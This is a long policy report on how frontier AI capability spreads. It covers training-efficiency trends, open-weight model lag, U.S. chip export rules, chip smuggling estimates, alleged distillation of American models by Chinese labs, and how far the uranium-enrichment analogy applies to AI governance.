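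Using a model of a given quality is also becoming cheaper. A study that Scher cites found that the price of completing a benchmark at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. However, training and running costs do not always fall together. The newer Qwen model needed a tenth of the training compute but cost more to run on the benchmarks because its answers were much longer.

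### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a developer with $1 million can train what would have cost $6 million the year before. A leader with $100 million can train what would have cost $600 million. The leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute. In the formula C = k ln F + b, the lead is

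0.168 × ln 100 ≈ 0.77

whatever happens to b, as long as both developers use the same methods. This is somewhat more than the difference of 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would raise the smaller developer's score by 0.77 in about 2.6 years, but the leader would gain just as much in that time.

In practice, the leaders also increase their spending. If a leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year and a smaller developer's budget stays the same, the leader's effective compute grows 21-fold a year (3.5 × 6) and the smaller developer's grows 6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller developer makes 59 percent of the leader's progress (ln 6 / ln 21), so it falls about five months further behind each year.

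This result could change if leading developers discover better methods first and keep them secret, or design their own chips, which would widen their lead. The lead would narrow if performance reached a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly improve on them. Smaller developers can also obtain a leading developer's model weights through open release or theft, without paying for the training.

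A lasting lead offers limited protection if a dangerous capability requires only a certain level of performance. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover most such capabilities first and others to reach them later. Leaders could use the time in between to build defences, such as tools that find software weaknesses before attackers do. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a much better model may not be able to counter a weapon designed with a weaker one.

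### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the performance of closed models an average of three months later, based on its index of many benchmarks. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January.

Tests of particular skills often show a longer lag. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, with results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would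 take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

Newer results are near the upper end of that range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. This does not show that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. In May, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind on nine benchmarks across five subjects. Two of the benchmarks had questions that developers could not have trained on.

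The choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference between four months and eight. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed well below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cybersecurity tests.

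These lags measure how soon a model with similar performance becomes available to download, not how soon a newcomer could train one. They do not account for the developer's spending, its failed experiments or any help from distillation, so entry could still be very expensive even when the lag is four months. The lags are also measured from the release of closed models, so they miss any stronger models that companies are still using only internally.

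A model several months behind the frontier can still be harmful. UK AISI warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer cannot withdraw it after release. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

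## Does AI capability spread by smuggling, theft and copying?

Illicit transfer helps AI capability spread, but it is probably not the main route. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, and American companies and agencies accuse eight Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs without permission. Those developers also rely on legally acquired chips, published research and their own engineers. Developers further behind can download an open-weight model.

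### What American export rules cover

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for sales to China of the more powerful H200.

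Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department had advised that export law did not cover these rentals because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

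A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Restricted companies are those from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Macau and 18 other countries. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

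The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The terms may still change, since the Commerce Department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

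The time a training run takes shows how strict the 750-chip threshold is:

t = F / (n·s·u)

Here F is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of chips, s is a chip's rated speed and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that, 750 of them would need more than fifty years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used for Grok 4. A restricted company could do useful smaller projects below the threshold, but it could not train a frontier model.

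The November rule removed a control on exporting model weights, which was part of a January 2025 framework that the government never enforced. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic disabled public access to both worldwide (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). By September Fable was generally available again.

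### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

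Both methods depend on guesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The share of smuggling that investigators detect could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and Epoch AI based its middle value of 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of cases comes from two sets of allegations, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

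Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

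All figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling or errors in the records could explain the difference of about $3 billion.

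By the same formula, 660,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. That is a significant quantity, even though no single developer could use them all this way, because they are spread among many buyers, who also need them for research and for serving customers.

### Prosecutions

In the largest American case, the Justice Department charged three people connected with Supermicro in March 2026 over a scheme with $2.5 billion in sales. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went on to China. Epoch AI thinks the true amount was higher, because other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers ended up in China. One of the three, Supermicro's co-founder, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

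On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against the owner of a Californian computer company over more than $300 million of servers whose alleged buyers included the Chinese government (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Other cases are much smaller. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over a few hundred chips (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026 over 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026).

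Most of these cases are still allegations, and their number depends partly on how hard the authorities look. CNAS (2025) complained that the Commerce Department's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because it refuses to support or repair them. Chinese buyers evidently still want them. Epoch AI notes that they could resell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. At those prices, export controls raise buyers' computing costs even when shipments get through.

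### Weights and trade secrets

A model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because the thief could run the model without paying to train it. None of the cases described here involves a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known leak came in 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. Llama was not the strongest model of its time, and Meta released a successor openly a few months later.

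The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no frontier model has been stolen. A company might not notice a theft, and neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce it.

Some alleged thefts of AI trade secrets have reached the courts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken information about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Rivalry between American companies also leads to such disputes. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

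Secrets of this kind can save a competitor from some expensive mistakes, but the competitor still has to build the system. Iran had drawings of the P-2 centrifuge for six years before it could start work on the machine.

### The accusations of distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that train on a rival's outputs in breach of its terms of service. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

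Anthropic published much larger numbers that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages, assuming that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
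| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures do not measure how much the companies learned. Some exchanges were used to tidy or grade data rather than to supply new answers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own systems. Public accusations may not have discouraged Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). At least 122 million of the 151 million must have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic.

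DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that their R1 model learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained some AI-generated text.

Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime too. China has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI companies, according to Martindale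 (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Critics point out that the American companies face similar complaints. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over song lyrics used to train Claude. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, but it is not evidence of whether the distillation took place.

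The strongest claim comes from American security agencies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies add that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

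Some details of the advisory are doubtful as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in the second half of 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also list gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use, as one that Moonshot allegedly distilled. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to want more evidence that distillation is the core of the strategy.

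### How much does distillation transfer?

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published a measurement of how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

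DeepSeek's published experiments suggest that the gains can be large. In 2025 its researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The same base model solved 47 percent when the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba generated twice as many exchanges in an average day as there were examples in DeepSeek's training set, though raw exchanges are not the same as selected examples.

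An older study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found narrower benefits from training open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its style convincingly but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. In contrast, Anthropic reports from its recent research that distilled reasoning helps even in subjects the exchanges barely touch. Both results could be right, because the base models of 2023 were much weaker and the examples contained less reasoning.

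In either case the student needs a capable base model, and distillation supplies only a small part of the text used to build one. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's table produced 2,000 tokens, the total for all five companies would be 380 billion, less than 3 percent of what V3 used. The developer must still pay for the rest of the training, which takes most of the computing.

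The security agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3, yet the model was still well behind the frontier in preliminary British and American cybersecurity tests. Distillation may transfer less capability than the agencies suppose, or Fable's safeguards may have kept the most useful cybersecurity answers out of the data. Anthropic says those safeguards made Zhipu give up on Fable and turn to other models.

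### Legal channels

Open release transfers more capability at once than any other legal channel, since anyone can download a complete model. A university or small company gets a model it could not have afforded to train. A developer close behind the frontier gains less, because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by several months, but it can still build on them or learn from their design.

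Published research is probably more important to those close followers. Most of the gains in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues studied came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its sister company DeepMind published the improved balance in 2022, so no competitor had to steal either idea. Newer methods may spread less freely now that leading companies publish less.

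Skilled staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, and most such moves are legal. But DeepSeek's example suggests that a strong developer can do without much foreign experience among its staff. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

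Renting may have given China as much computing capacity as smuggling, or far more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese companies could have had access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The lower figure is close to the central estimate for smuggled chips. The range is wide because providers do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that such rentals were possible before November 2026, so the new rule may reduce China's supply of computing more than further prosecutions of smugglers would.

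### What the recipient still has to supply

Khan's customers bought designs, parts, finished machines and advice. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| What Khan's customers bought | Closest counterpart in AI | What the recipient still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Published research, stolen trade secrets | Chips, data, engineers and money for failed experiments |
| Parts | Smuggled or rented chips | Power and networks for its own chips; training methods, data and staff in either case |
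| Finished machines | Model weights, released openly or stolen | Chips to run the model and some skill to adapt it |
| Advice | Staff who change employers, distilled answers | A good base model and the computing to train it |

Smuggled AI chips are more useful on arrival than Khan's centrifuge parts were. Libya could not assemble a working machine from its P-2 parts, but a smuggled AI server comes from a normal factory and should work once installed. The buyer's main difficulty is getting thousands of servers to work together, much as Khan's customers had to link single centrifuges into a cascade.

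### Is illicit transfer the main route?

Developers just behind the frontier need computing power most, followed by good training methods. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that China acquired about two-thirds of its chips legally or made them itself. The formula for capability scores, C = k ln F + b, gives a rough idea of what the smuggled third is worth. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from other sources, so another 660,000 would raise its total by a factor of 1.55. If training runs grew in proportion, the gain would be

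0.168 × ln 1.55 ≈ 0.07

With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving at the estimated rate, frontier models gain about 0.57 a year (0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297). Smuggled chips would add about seven weeks of progress (three weeks to three months across Epoch AI's range). A company that depended heavily on smugglers would gain more, and extra chips also speed up research. Seven weeks is a meaningful share of a lag of four to eight months, but without smuggled chips these developers would probably still be less than a year behind.

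No similar calculation is possible for distillation. It could be worth more than smuggling to a developer that already has a strong base model, because it replaces expensive data and some of the trial and error of post-training. The agencies' description of distillation as the core of China's AI strategy might be right for some companies' post-training, but it is unlikely to be right for their development as a whole, since distillation does not provide the base model or the computers.

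Uranium enrichment only partly fits the idea that restricted technologies spread by theft. Most of the countries on Kemp's list started from published reports, and the black market served a few technically weaker states. In AI, the Chinese companies accused of distillation include some of the strongest developers outside the United States. They release many of their models for anyone to download, so weaker developers have less need to smuggle or steal.

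## How closely does training a frontier model resemble enriching uranium?

For a state that wants to match the world's best models, training a frontier model is a lot like enriching uranium. Both require a large plant full of scarce equipment, and other governments can refuse to sell the equipment and can usually see the plant. The resemblance mostly disappears for a small group satisfied with last year's capability, because it can download a finished model instead of building a plant.

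### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the most developed version of the comparison, which matches two chains of production. Miners extract uranium ore and refine it into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, and enrichment then turns the uranium into reactor fuel or weapons material. Chip factories turn raw materials into AI chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor either.

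Read literally, this comparison matches chips to yellowcake, although training does not use up the chips. Sastry and colleagues correct the match in a footnote. Chips process the training data, so a chip is closer to a centrifuge and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. This version fits better, since a single chip or centrifuge achieves little by itself.

Capacity is also easy to express as a number in both cases. Inspectors use a country's enrichment capacity to calculate its breakout time, the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The rough equivalent for training is the number of operations in a run divided by the combined speed of the chips. For example, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would take about 145 days to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used for Grok 4. Someone who knows how many chips a data centre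 holds can therefore estimate how soon its owner could finish a secret training run.

Sastry and colleagues think governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI, because anyone can copy data and algorithms but only one user can hold a particular chip. Controls on AI chips would also leave most computing unaffected. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

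### How few companies make the chips

According to a textbook that Sastry and colleagues cite, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design.

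A state that needs several controlled items cannot finish its plant until it has the one that is hardest to get, so the fairest comparison is between one manufacturer and six. The number of manufacturers does not show whether a buyer could make the item itself, and chips are much harder for a buyer to make than centrifuges. In Kemp's cases, ten to twenty engineers typically developed a basic centrifuge in about two years. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chip industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

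But a product with one manufacturer can have many sellers. Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, resellers and cloud providers, so a state that could never make a leading chip may still be able to buy or rent thousands. Khan's customers had no comparable open market for complete centrifuges.

### An inspectorate and a treaty for AI

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the 2024 study, proposes two institutions based on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would develop safety standards and check whether countries follow them, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large numbers of leading chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The nuclear treaty has a similar rule for exports of nuclear material and processing equipment.

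The agreement could begin with a registry of who owns which chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. Auditors could later check a random sample of the entries, and manufacturers could build in features that reveal a chip's location. Only a few governments would have to cooperate, because the critical suppliers are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

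Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years. This makes them easier to control than centrifuges in one respect, since an old centrifuge can keep making weapons material for as long as it runs, while an old chip gradually becomes useless for competing at the frontier.

The proposal depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if extra computing stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. Algorithms have improved quickly, but so far the best models have not become cheap to train.

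Two of Belfield's other judgements look less secure than they did in 2024. Belfield described smuggling as "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Belfield also thought the most likely outcome was an agency made up of American allies, without China. Such an agency could not inspect the Chinese developers behind many open-weight models.

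*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to check on countries. It gives a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI a high rating for feasibility, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. Companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but they can choose what to leave out. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest of these tools to counting centrifuges, gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

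Inspectors would learn less from even a complete inventory of chips than from its nuclear equivalent. Uranium that enters a plant has to leave it as product or tails, so inspectors who find a shortfall can suspect that some is missing. Training leaves no material to weigh, and an inspector could confirm that every chip is in its rack and still not know what it had been computing. Belfield describes the idea of sending a mathematical challenge to random chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run.

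Even if inspectors could establish what a country is doing with AI, other governments would still have to decide how to respond. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage concludes from events in Iran that an inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. In June 2025, the IAEA had detailed figures for Iran's enriched uranium, but Israel and the United States still bombed the country's plants.

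### The objections

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They accept that chips come closest, but expect the dominance of today's manufacturers to be temporary and think better algorithms may reduce the need for the most advanced chips. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), calling enriched uranium a physical bottleneck that is "genuinely hard to get around".

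These critics probably overrate the nuclear bottleneck. Horowitz and Kahn describe enriched uranium as a specialised mineral of limited availability, but a state with centrifuges can make it from ordinary uranium. Other countries can then deny it enriched uranium only by keeping it from having an enrichment plant, and Kemp argues that most states could build one unaided. Leading chips are a tighter bottleneck by that standard. Klyman and Piliero, who are also critics, agree in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs and that governments can control computing power.

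The two sides are closer on what such controls can achieve. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country a period of advantage before its competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues similarly say that controls on computing may affect when others get a capability, but not whether they get it. How long that period lasts and how much anyone can do with it remain in dispute.

The critics also object that AI has too many uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. An AI model has no such line, because the same system that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

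The same centrifuges can make both fuel and weapons material, which blurs the line between civilian and military enrichment, but inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235. Nobody can measure a model's danger that way, so some governments have used the amount of computing that went into its training as a substitute, with 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold. This measure becomes less accurate every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a developer could then match a model trained at the threshold with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the level that attracts scrutiny.

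Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon has an all-or-nothing value that AI lacks. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a somewhat better model is only somewhat more useful. This is a good reason to doubt that being a few months behind in AI is like not having the bomb. The argument is weaker for specific dangers. A model that can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid poses a threat that a slightly weaker model does not, and to that extent the capability is all-or-nothing too.

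The hardest objection to answer is that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear history has no parallel to this. A state with centrifuge drawings still has to build a plant, but a person with moderate skill in machine learning can use copied weights immediately. Stealing enriched uranium also leaves the owner with less than the records show, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place. Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training is a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. The best reply is that companies can still guard weights they have not released, although Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had security good enough to stop organised criminals reliably. Users also need chips to run a copied model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

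### What people use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many use the comparison in ways that do not require the technologies to be very similar.

Some authors borrow concepts. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for instance, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A chip agreement among American allies could look the same to China. The plan has also encouraged bolder proposals, since it shows that governments once seriously discussed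 giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

Hatz concludes that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook these uses. This fairly answers the claim that the comparison is worthless. But the review covered only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations, so it probably under-represents authors who considered the comparison and found it unhelpful. The uses it describes also provide no evidence about how AI will spread. The comparison can provide such evidence only if AI shares the features that kept enrichment scarce.

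### Feature by feature

| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Training a frontier model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Centrifuges, which many states could learn to make | Leading AI chips, which very few companies can make | Well: both depend on specialised equipment, though chips are harder to make and easier to buy |
| Minimum scale | Around 10,000 SWU for one simple weapon a year | Hundreds of trillions of trillions of operations, and rising | Partly: both need many machines, but a weapons plant can be small |
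| Tacit knowledge | Slowed newcomers more than it stopped them | Needed to choose methods and keep thousands of chips working together | Well for training, poorly for using a finished model |
| Detectability | Small plants are easy to hide | Large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not | Partly: the plant is easier to find and harder to inspect |
| Demand | Most states did not want weapons and could buy fuel | Governments and companies almost everywhere want AI | Poorly: general usefulness gives more of them a reason to try |
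| Output | One weapon uses up its uranium | Copying does not use up the weights | Not at all: one success can supply everyone |
| Dangerous threshold | Nearly fixed by physics | The frontier rises while the cost of past results falls | Poorly: yesterday's barrier does not hold |

The differences in scale and detectability are closely connected. A state enriching enough uranium for one simple weapon a year would use about 57 kilowatts on average, at a modern plant's 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. To show how visible AI is, Belfield includes a picture of a 960-megawatt data centre campus, which would draw about 17,000 times as much power. If the state's centrifuges used four times as much energy per SWU, the ratio would still be more than 4,000. Belfield expects the largest training run possible in 2030 to need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

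A state could therefore hide a bomb plant much more easily than a frontier data centre. Individual chips, however, are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them with the instruments they use for nuclear material. A data centre that is training a model may also look much like one that is serving customers, so inspectors could easily find the building but have little idea what it is being used for.

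On tacit knowledge, Sastry and colleagues argue that information about nuclear weapons design has often not been enough for a country to build one, and they cite Kemp and Ouagrham-Gormley in support. Kemp himself puts more weight on motive, since most states that mastered the centrifuge chose not to build weapons. If a lack of motive kept published nuclear information harmless, AI developers cannot expect the same protection, because many people have a reason to use what they publish.

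According to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, which illustrates the difference in demand. But a country that wants to use AI may not want to train a frontier model. It can rent access to a foreign model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one, much as Sweden runs reactors on fuel enriched abroad. Both arrangements depend on trust in the supplier. A government that saw Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026 might reasonably want its own model, regardless of the cost.

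The computing needed to match an existing AI model falls sixfold a year, by one estimate, and this decline separates AI training from uranium enrichment more than any difference in price. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion. If the enrichment work for a simple weapon also fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10,000 SWU to about 46 in three years, which a single one of Urenco's common 2003 centrifuges could do in fourteen months. In reality, a more efficient weapon design can roughly halve the uranium needed, but Dirac's formula fixes the work required to enrich each kilogram, and no improvement in centrifuges can reduce it.

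Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. This distinction explains much of the disagreement about the nuclear comparison. The same export control can work reasonably well for the first purpose and fail at the second.

### A state that wants to match the frontier

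A rich country with good engineers but no advanced chip industry could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months if it acquired 100,000 H100s. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the same chips would need almost two years for the following year's frontier run. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, because the leaders would use them too. Unlike a state that wants a bomb, which can stop buying centrifuges once it has enough, the country would have to increase its computing capacity about fivefold every year to keep up, and so would have to get past export controls repeatedly.

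The supplier's decision therefore matters a great deal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would receive hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Even 300,000 chips no better than the H100 could complete Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks. Toner rejected companies' defence of such sales, that China would otherwise make the same offer, because China was not able to make the chips.

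China is harder to hold back than the country in this example because it already has excellent developers and makes some of its own chips. Controls may have slowed China, but it is still competing.

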